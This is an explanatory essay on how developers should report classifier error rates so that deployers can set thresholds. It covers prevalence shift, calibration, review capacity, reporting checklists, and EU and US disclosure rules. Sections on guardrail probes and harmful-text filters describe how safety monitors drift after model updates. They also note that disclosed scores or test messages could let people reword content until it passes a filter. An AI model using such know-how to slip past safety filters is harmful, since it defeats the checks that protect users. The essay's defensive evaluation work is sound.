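Suppose a system finds 75% of positive cases and flags 5% of negative ones. On a benchmark where half the cases are positive, its precision is 94%. If only one case in a hundred is positive, 10,000 cases produce 75 correct flags and 495 false ones, so its precision falls to 13%.

Prevalence can also change which system a deployer should buy, as the cost curves for systems A and B showed. If prevalence falls from 10% to 1% and the error rates stay the same, deployer Y should switch from B's loose setting to A's strict one.

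To estimate prevalence, a deployer can use past records or label a random sample of its cases. Rare events require a large sample. If a deployer finds 10 positives in 1,000 cases, the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the precision of the system above could be from 7% to 22%.

A deployer can also work backwards from the share of cases that the system flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

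If the system above flags 6.4% of local cases, the estimate is 2%. This method needs no labels, but when positive cases are rare, a small change in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the local false positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would drop to 0.6%. Other methods use the system's probabilities instead of its flags, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

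### Adjusting probabilities

If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the deployer can convert each one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is positive equal the odds for the whole population multiplied by the strength of the evidence in that case. A change in prevalence alters only the population odds. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, therefore adjust probabilities by multiplying the odds:

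local odds = stated odds × [local prevalence / (1 − local prevalence)] ÷ [test prevalence / (1 − test prevalence)].

For example, suppose a system gives a case a 90% probability of being positive, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the developer calibrated the system on balanced data and only 1% of local cases are positive, the deployer multiplies the odds by 1/99. This gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8%, so a deployer with a risk threshold of 10% should not flag the case. The deployer could make the same decisions by applying a threshold of 92% to the original scores.

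The formula needs the prevalence in the developer's data, which developers don't always publish. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead infers an "implicit prior", the prevalence that would be consistent with the model's own probabilities. If the system gave a positive case a probability of 0, no adjustment of this kind can raise it, because multiplying odds of zero always gives zero.

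To test what happens without an adjustment, Godau and colleagues trained neural networks for 30 medical imaging tasks, then made some classes up to ten times as common as others in the images that stood in for local cases. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew. Recalibrating the networks with the expected local prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero, and decisions based on the corrected probabilities incurred 25% less loss on average. Thresholds tuned on the balanced test images did not carry over to the new prevalence. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

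This was an easy test for the correction because Godau and colleagues changed the prevalence by drawing different numbers of images from the same collections, so the images were no harder to classify than before.

### When the cases themselves differ

Both conversions assume that local positive cases resemble the test's positive cases, and that local negative cases resemble its negative ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term "prior probability shift" for a change that meets this condition. The assumption is safest when the developer made the test by artificially balancing a sample from the deployer's own population. If the relationship between a case's features and the right answer has changed in an unknown way, Bayes' theorem cannot correct for the change.

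In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) describe a hypothetical doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. About 10% of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have such an infection.

| Where researchers tested it | TPR | FPR | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic, compared with orthopaedic patients | 97% | 3% | 78% |
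| General population | 72% | 8% | 50% |

The doctor could convert the first study's results to the right prevalence and still greatly overestimate the test's accuracy. Many conditions are a matter of degree, and tests make most of their mistakes near the dividing line between ill and healthy. People near that line were much more common in the general population than in the hospital study.

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which prevalence was significantly associated with one or both error rates in about a third of them. For each percentage point increase in prevalence, the false positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* nevertheless advises readers to treat both rates as stable "for all intents and purposes". That is reasonable for a small change in prevalence within one clinic, but risky when a test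 moves from a hospital to general practice. A deployer whose setting differs that much from the one in the published evaluation needs to test the system on its own cases.

### Three results for one satellite-image system

The Internal Waves Service uses a neural network to search satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, which travel below the ocean's surface. Experts check the images the network flags. Missing a wave matters less than having an expert check an image without one, because the satellite returns to the same place every 12 days. About one image in 20 shows a wave, but the service trained and tested the network on equal numbers of images with and without waves.

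In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) propose reporting results side by side from a balanced test, a test at the local prevalence, and live use. The table shows precision, with the true positive rate in brackets.

| Model | Balanced test | Test at 5% prevalence | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 79.4% (96.4%) | Not reported | 19.2% (96.3%) |
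| New | 99.6% (82.7%) | 92.7% (82.7%) | 79.4% (66.9%) |

For the old model, prevalence explains nearly the whole gap. Its results on balanced data imply a false positive rate of about 25%, which gives a precision of 17% at a prevalence of 5%. Anyone who knew the prevalence could have predicted that experts would spend most of their time on images without waves.

Prevalence explains only 7 points of the new model's 20-point drop in precision. The model was also worse at telling the images apart in live use, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.993 in the test. Pinelo and colleagues had committed to publishing the live result before they knew what it was. The test at 5% prevalence was too optimistic, as they acknowledge, but it was still a much better guide to live performance than the balanced test.

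The live figures come from 41,906 images that experts reviewed in July and August 2026. The experts look first at the images with the highest scores, so the sample was not random, and precision over all flagged images is probably lower than 79.4%. A deployer can avoid this bias by having reviewers also check some randomly chosen cases.

As Pinelo and colleagues point out, adjusting the probabilities would not have raised precision at a given true positive rate, because it does not change the ranking.

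### When a deployer can review only a fixed number of cases

Suppose a deployer receives 10,000 cases a day, of which 100 are positive, and its staff can check 200. System A's strict setting flags 159 cases, including 60 positives. Its middle setting flags 570, including 75 positives. Only 3.6% of the 411 extra flags are positive, but a deployer with a risk threshold of 2% would want to check them if it had the staff. Because this deployer can check only 200 cases, it should check those with the highest scores, which will include at least 60 positives. If it used the middle setting and checked the first 200 flags to arrive, it would find only about 26 positives.

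Staff capacity therefore sets this deployer's threshold, rather than the cost ratio. The cost ratio still limits how many cases are worth checking, so a deployer with a risk threshold of 10% should not check the 411 extra cases even if its staff have time.

A deployer that cannot wait to rank a whole day's cases can choose the threshold at which the expected number of flags matches its capacity:

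expected flags = number of cases × [TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)].

This threshold has to change with the workload. If the number of cases doubles but the staff stays the same, the deployer can check only half the share of cases it could before.

An ordinary decision curve assumes that the deployer can act on every flag. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) shows how to calculate the "realized net benefit" when the deployer can't act on them all, for example because a hospital has only three free intensive-care beds. The hospital can recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. A false positive does more harm in a converted bed, so those beds need a higher risk threshold than the first three.

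Flagging the people with the highest scores is not always best if a flag only encourages someone to ask for help. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) imagine 100 people, of whom 10% would request a service unprompted and 60% would if flagged. The provider can serve 20 people and chooses at random if more apply. The people's chances of needing the service are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the system ranks them perfectly.

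| Share flagged | Expected requests | People served | Of these, people who need the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 20 | **14.2** |
| Top 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging the top 20% fills every place, but flagging the top 30% does very slightly better because the extra high-risk applicants displace some people who applied unprompted. If nobody applies unprompted, there is no gain. Ignoring capacity altogether is a more serious mistake. In a simulation based on hospital sepsis data, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit.

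### Noticing that a threshold has stopped working

The share of cases flagged is easy to monitor, but it can change for different reasons. Suppose the system with a 75% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate usually flags 5.7% of cases, and this rises to 10%. Prevalence may have risen from 1% to 7%, or the false positive rate may have risen from 5% to 9%. The deployer can tell which by checking a sample of flagged cases, because about 54% of them will be positive if prevalence rose, but only 7.5% if the false positive rate did.

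Thresholds can go out of date quickly. Pinelo and colleagues tested their new model on images that experts reviewed within about ten days after the test set was complete. At the same threshold, the false positive rate rose from 0.34% to 1.0%, and precision at a prevalence of 5% fell from 92.7% to 81.0%. AUROC fell only from 0.993 to 0.987. The test covered a single short period, so it does not show a trend.

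### Safety thresholds after a language model update

An update to the system can move the error rates much further. Some developers screen prompts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and gives a higher score to prompts that look harmful. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with an updated version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. In 11 of their 18 main comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

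The largest rise in the false positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service that receives 990,000 safe prompts, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The rise happened when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model, which is a bigger change than most routine updates. A more routine update, from one instruction-following version of Mistral 7B to the next, cut the false positive rate by about 95%, but it also cut the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%.

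The first nine comparisons were mostly between base models and the instruction-following models that replaced them, and the rate changed by a factor of two or more in eight of them. The other nine mostly covered new versions and later training stages of instruction-following models, and the rate changed that much in three. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

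AUROC gave almost no warning, moving by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, because it measures only whether harmful prompts score above benign ones. If an update raises every score by 0.1, the order stays the same and so does AUROC, but a probe with a threshold of 0.8 now also flags every prompt that used to score between 0.7 and 0.8. Real updates change both the average and the spread of the scores. Together, these two changes in the benign prompts' scores accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons from the second part of the study.

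A deployer can detect the problem by keeping the benign prompts it used to set the threshold, scoring them with the updated model and counting how many exceed the threshold. In a wider set of 156 comparisons, this check caught 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two, and it raised false alarms in 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases with such a change.

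### Re-setting the threshold

The deployer can use the same stored prompts to set a new threshold. With 1,000 benign prompts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the deployer sets the threshold so that the ten highest-scoring prompts reach it. This needs no new labels or retraining. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold this way brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target on average. A single reset is less exact because only ten prompts determine the threshold, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the deployer receives now.

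Re-setting the threshold restores the false positive rate but not necessarily the true positive rate. After the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positive rate, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. Measuring the true positive rate requires labelled harmful prompts, as Shire and Kim note. A deployer that considers misses very serious may then prefer a different threshold, or the old model.

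A developer can spare deployers some of this work. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes how to rescale a security detector's scores with every release so that each score keeps the same false positive rate. A threshold of 0.3 always gives a false positive rate of 1%, 0.5 gives 0.1% and 0.7 gives 0.01%. One deployer can block cases at 0.5 and another can send cases for review at 0.3, and neither has to change its threshold after an update.

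Berlin tested the method on card payments that were not used to set the scale. At the 1% and 0.1% thresholds, the actual false positive rates were 1.02% and 0.1005%. The test used only one version of one detector, so it does not show how accurate the scale stays from one release to the next. Rescaling also does not show how many positive cases a new version detects, so the developer still has to publish new true positive rates.

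### Stating which cases and which version

Developers should state where the test cases came from, what share were positive, and whether they balanced the sample. Without this information, a deployer cannot convert the results or judge whether its own cases are similar enough. Developers should also name the exact version they tested and give the dates of the test and of the cases in it. With each new version, they should publish new thresholds and error rates, even if AUROC has not changed.

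For the satellite model, such an entry could state that a threshold of 0.935 gave a false positive rate of 0.34% on images collected up to 21 June 2026, 5% of which showed waves. A user reading it in July would know to check the rate on newer images before relying on it.

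## What to put in the report, and what rules and developers provide now

A ten-item report can give deployers with different risk thresholds the information they need. Most of the results come from one set of scored test cases, so much of the developer's extra work is describing the test properly.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| 1. Decision | What a deployer would do with a flagged case, and what it would do without the system |
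| 2. Version and settings | The exact version, the prompt and other settings, how the system calculates its score, and the test dates |
| 3. Test cases | Where they came from, the prevalence, who labelled them, and how many the developer left out and why |
| 4. Operating points | Score thresholds with the true and false positive rates and the counts behind them |
| 5. Score distributions | Separate plots of the scores of positive and negative cases |
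| 6. Calibration | A calibration plot, or a statement that the scores are not probabilities |
| 7. Decision curve | Net benefit over a range of risk thresholds chosen before the test, with both defaults |
| 8. Subgroups | Items 4 and 6 for each group whose error rates may differ |
| 9. Uncertainty | An interval for every rate, or an upper limit where the test found no errors |
| 10. Case-level file | The score and correct answer for every test case, if possible |

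For a language model that can decline to answer, item 4 is the number of right, wrong and declined answers at each stated penalty. For an agent, it is the number of runs and successes on each task.

The first item matters because the same error rates can be good enough for one role but not for another. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that looks for melanoma in pictures of moles. If the system replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups at a hospital, it should perform better than the dermatologists. Weaker performance may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

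### Settings and excluded cases

The second item has to cover settings because they can change a threshold's effect. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable configurations of the prompt and output. Accuracy, measured as agreement with human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different topics depending on the configuration.

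Yorke also examined a rule that would send every answer scoring below 0.99 to a human reviewer. This threshold flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41.0% in another. The table compares the default configuration with one in which the model reasoned step by step before answering.

| Configuration | Answers flagged | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
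| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

In the default configuration, reviewers would see about 240 of the 365 answers that differed from the human coding, but with reasoning they would see fewer than ten of 378. Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. Each score was the highest probability of any topic at one point in the output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. A deployer who copied the procedure would have the same problem, so a developer should publish how it extracts scores along with the threshold.

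Answers sometimes varied even when the settings were the same. When Yorke ran the default configuration five times, 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once. A deployer that needs stable answers should look for results from repeated runs.

The third item should include the number of excluded cases because leaving out hard cases makes a system look better. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. Its accuracy on the 291 excluded questions was about 40%. A deployer who saw only the higher figure would expect too much accuracy, unless they could identify questions like the excluded ones and give them to people.

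Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out two other ways medical test data can mislead. If a developer puts some of a patient's images in the training data and others in the test data, the results may poorly predict performance on new patients. A test set can also have the right shares of women and of Black patients but very few Black women. Developers should therefore give the number of cases for combinations of groups, not just for each group.

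### What to keep when space or privacy is limited

A report with room for only one table of results should give the number of positive and negative cases in each band of scores. The edges of the bands should be thresholds that deployers are likely to use. This hypothetical table describes a test on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The developer needs to publish only the first three columns, because readers can calculate the rest. The last three columns show what happens if a deployer uses each band's lower edge as both its score threshold and its risk threshold.

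| Score | Positive cases | Negative cases | Share positive | TPR | FPR | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 41 | 19 | 68% | 41% | 2% | 28 |
| 20% to 40% | 21 | 49 | 30% | 62% | 8% | 45 |
| 10% to 20% | 18 | 102 | 15% | 80% | 19% | 61 |
| 5% to 10% | 11 | 149 | 7% | 91% | 35% | 74 |
| Below 5% | 9 | 581 | 2% | 100% | 100% | – |

These ten counts give a rough calibration plot, four useful operating points and four points on the decision curve. They also imply an AUROC of about 0.87 and are enough to calculate confidence intervals. The main loss is detail between the edges, so a deployer with a threshold of 7%, for example, has to use the results at 5% or 10%.

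*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, by Van Calster and colleagues, recommends four items as essential for medical models:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

The band table is a coarse version of the last item and approximates the other three. Readers can use the plot of probabilities to estimate the true and false positive rates at any threshold.

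The four items suit a model that gives probabilities to doctors whose patients resemble those in the test. The longer list adds a table of thresholds and counts for systems whose scores are not probabilities, such as face matchers, and for deployers with a different prevalence. It leaves out AUROC because deployers don't need it to choose a threshold, and readers can calculate it from the operating points. Developers with little space should still keep the first three items on the longer list, which take only a few lines. Without them, a deployer cannot tell whether the results apply to its own cases.

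Score bands also suit confidential data because they contain no individual records. If a band or subgroup has only a few people, the developer should merge it with another, since someone who knows that a patient took part might otherwise work out that patient's diagnosis. A case-level file with only scores and correct answers reveals little about anyone, but each extra column, such as age or hospital, makes people easier to identify. A developer could publish the two-column file and share the extra columns under a confidentiality agreement.

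### Voluntary reporting guidelines

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany machine learning models. A model card describes the model's intended use, its test data and its performance for different groups. It also states the decision threshold and why the developer chose it. One of the original examples, for a detector of smiling faces, gives several error rates for each group, but all at a threshold of 0.5. A deployer who wants to use a different threshold cannot work out the error rates from that card.

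TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline for researchers reporting on medical prediction models. Researchers following it should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. It also mentions clinical utility, ranking and calibration. The guideline covers much of the list above, but it lets researchers choose the measures, and it applies to studies rather than products.

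*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for people who read such studies. It has 18 questions for judging whether an evaluation is biased and whether it applies to the reader's own patients, so a hospital can use it to check a vendor's evidence. The reviews that informed the tool found that most studies of AI prediction models were poorly conducted and poorly reported, so publishing a guideline has evidently not been enough to make researchers follow it.

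Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, take a different approach. Instead of asking developers to fill in another form, they collect published results automatically and show readers what is missing. They applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models:

- 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer.
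- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards look for.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported results.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases.

Developers gave less detail than outside testers did. For 180 pairs that both reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside testers supplied 16.6% of them. The database may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere, so the true gap could be smaller.

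Each card shows whether readers could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether it is comparable with others. None of these four checks covers whether the developer gave error rates at more than one threshold. A developer could do well on all of them with a carefully documented accuracy figure that is of little use to a deployer whose errors have unusual consequences.

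### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Under *Article 15* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider, usually the developer, must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also cover the intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. When appropriate, they must include results for specific groups and information about the test data.

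These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

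The duties match several of the ten items, but the Act requires no particular metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin cancer app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy", but a system that never flagged anything could score about as well because melanomas are rare. A provider that declared only such a figure would arguably satisfy the wording of Article 15.

A deployer could reply that Article 13 also requires enough transparency for it to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. That reading is reasonable, since a hospital can hardly choose an appropriate threshold from overall accuracy alone. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no case law, official guidelines or adopted standards that settle what level of accuracy is appropriate. They expect a European standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, which was still being drafted in January 2026, to focus on procedures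 and leave the difficult value judgements to providers.

The Act also requires providers to list and justify their metrics in technical documentation, and to report accuracy for relevant groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that separate metrics would suit this documentation better than a combined one such as F1, because a combined metric hides how the provider weighed different errors. They also warn that any fixed weight for a missed melanoma assumes that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject. Publishing the counts doesn't solve that problem, but it lets hospitals and patients make the judgement themselves.

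Yorke examined 37 UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services and found similar gaps. The UK and EU documents both call for testing and human oversight, but they leave most choices of metrics and acceptance thresholds to providers and public bodies. One UK framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That standard counts all unacceptable outputs equally, however much harm they do.

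The documents also do not consistently require anyone to report how many outputs a review threshold flags, although that number varied greatly in Yorke's experiment. Public bodies using the UK's template for transparency records can leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, in which case an outsider may be unable to tell which published results apply. A public body can also have a developer's duties. Yorke notes that if it builds a classifier on a bought-in model, it may count as the provider under the AI Act.

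### US rules for health software

The United States is removing a disclosure requirement for predictive tools in health record software (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Since January 2025, federally certified software has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert. These include who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. A final rule known as HTI-5 ends this requirement on 28 December 2026.

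The health department's technology office, ONC, had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule removes only 14. It still removes the disclosure requirement for predictive tools. The California Attorney General (2026) had compared these disclosures to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal.

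The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still reviews devices that need its approval, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside that review. For those tools, the remaining federal safeguard is a rule against discrimination. Who is responsible for newer devices is also in dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices.

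Hospitals can still demand the information in their purchase contracts and ask for it again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. They could ask for the ten items above in the same way. A large hospital group will probably get them more easily than a small clinic, which is an argument for a legal minimum.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often reviewers overrule a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved. This is useful evidence against letting the AI refuse treatment by itself. The figures don't measure wrong approvals, but the programme could do so by having reviewers check a random sample of approved requests.

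### What developers and testers publish now

Current practice varies greatly. The table compares some of the results discussed in earlier sections.

| Results | What readers get | Can deployers apply their own costs? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's fingerprint report card | Miss rates and score thresholds at several false match rates, with confidence bounds | Yes, if they know their prevalence |
| METR's time horizons | Horizons at 50% and 80% success, with the raw results | Yes, for similar tasks |
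| Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge | Accuracy, right minus wrong answers, and hallucination rate | Yes, for the model's behaviour in that test |
| OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison | Shares of right, wrong and declined answers | Yes, for the models' default behaviour |
| Reports on nine language models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed | Scores on dozens of benchmarks, but no calibration results | Not by using the model's confidence as a probability |

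Three of the five examples come from independent testers. This fits the pattern Reuel and colleagues found, although five examples chosen for other reasons are weak evidence.

A table of operating points is well suited to safety filters because their customers already choose between settings. In 2025, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offered harmful-text filters with several levels. Google's Gemini API based its levels on how likely the text was to be harmful, while Microsoft's Azure based them on how severe the harm was. A label such as "medium" therefore meant different things in different products, and customers could not learn a filter's error rate from the label alone.

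A provider could fix this by publishing a table with one row per level for each kind of harm. Suppose a filter's three levels block 60%, 80% and 90% of harmful messages, and 0.1%, 1% and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of a customer's 10,000 messages are harmful, moving from the first level to the second blocks 20 more harmful messages and 89 more harmless ones, or about 4.5 harmless messages for each harmful one. Moving to the third level blocks 10 more harmful messages and 396 more harmless ones, or about 40 for each. A homework service for children might accept both steps, while a forum for adult novelists might reject even the first. Where levels depend on severity, the provider should also report results for mild and severe content separately, because missing severe content does more harm.

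System cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new language models, can contain results that deployers with different risk thresholds can use. The most useful are pairs of error rates from the same version of a model, such as the share of harmful requests it answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses, which together form one operating point. The shares of questions a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer are also useful, as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini showed. A refusal rate for harmful requests is much less useful by itself, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect result.

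Even a complete pair describes only the model's behaviour under the tested instructions. A company that deploys the model with its own instructions needs results for several levels of caution or must run its own test.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

A report can be worthwhile even if hardly anyone opens it on a normal day, because a hospital needs to choose a threshold only occasionally. ONC justified its decision partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, as some public commenters on the rule pointed out.

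Too much detail can still confuse the people who do need it. Reuel and colleagues therefore show the same records in two views. The default view explains the main caveats in plain language, and a research view gives the settings and technical details. All the policy specialists they interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they had little time. The interviewees generally liked the cards, but the team has yet to study systematically how well people use them.

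A layered report on a classifier could start with a one-page summary, then give the operating points and plots, and end with the case-level file. The summary should avoid a single grade, because a grade would bring back the developer's assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. It could instead state the range of risk thresholds for which the system is better than both defaults, and the settings that suit different parts of that range.

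Sellers may also choose the range, threshold or test cases that flatter their product. Developers can reduce this risk by publicly registering their plans before a test, but in the records that Reuel and colleagues collected, the field for a link to such a plan was always empty. A full table of operating points makes a flattering range less of a problem, because buyers can calculate results for their own thresholds. The table does not help if the seller chose easy test cases, so buyers also need independent tests or a trial on their own cases.

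Disclosing more about a safety filter may help people get around it. A table of error rates could show an attacker which kinds of harmful content the filter often misses, though not which messages will get through. A case-level file that included the test messages would be much more dangerous, since it would contain messages that get past the filter. Developers can leave out the messages and still publish the scores and correct answers. They can also avoid showing scores to end users, who could otherwise reword a message until its score fell below the threshold.

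If even the error rates are too sensitive to publish, a developer can give them only to customers, but then most researchers and the people affected by the system cannot check the evidence. In the first three months of the Medicare pilot, the government sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it, and the public found out only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A reasonable compromise is for an independent tester to see everything and publish the overall error rates, while customers also get the details for each kind of content.

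The last common objection is cost. The US government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers the whole rule and doesn't isolate the cost of the disclosures about predictive tools. The extra tables and plots cost almost nothing once the test is done. The expensive parts are finding enough rare cases, testing subgroups and repeating the work for each new version.

Those costs are easier to bear if the developer pays them once for all its customers. If 50 customers each had to label 10,000 cases to find enough rare positives, they would label 500,000 in total. Each customer should still check the system on some of its own cases, but it can use a much smaller sample if it only needs to confirm that the published rates roughly hold. A small developer that cannot afford a large test can still publish its counts. The intervals will be wide, and cautious deployers can see from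 them that the evidence is too weak for their needs.
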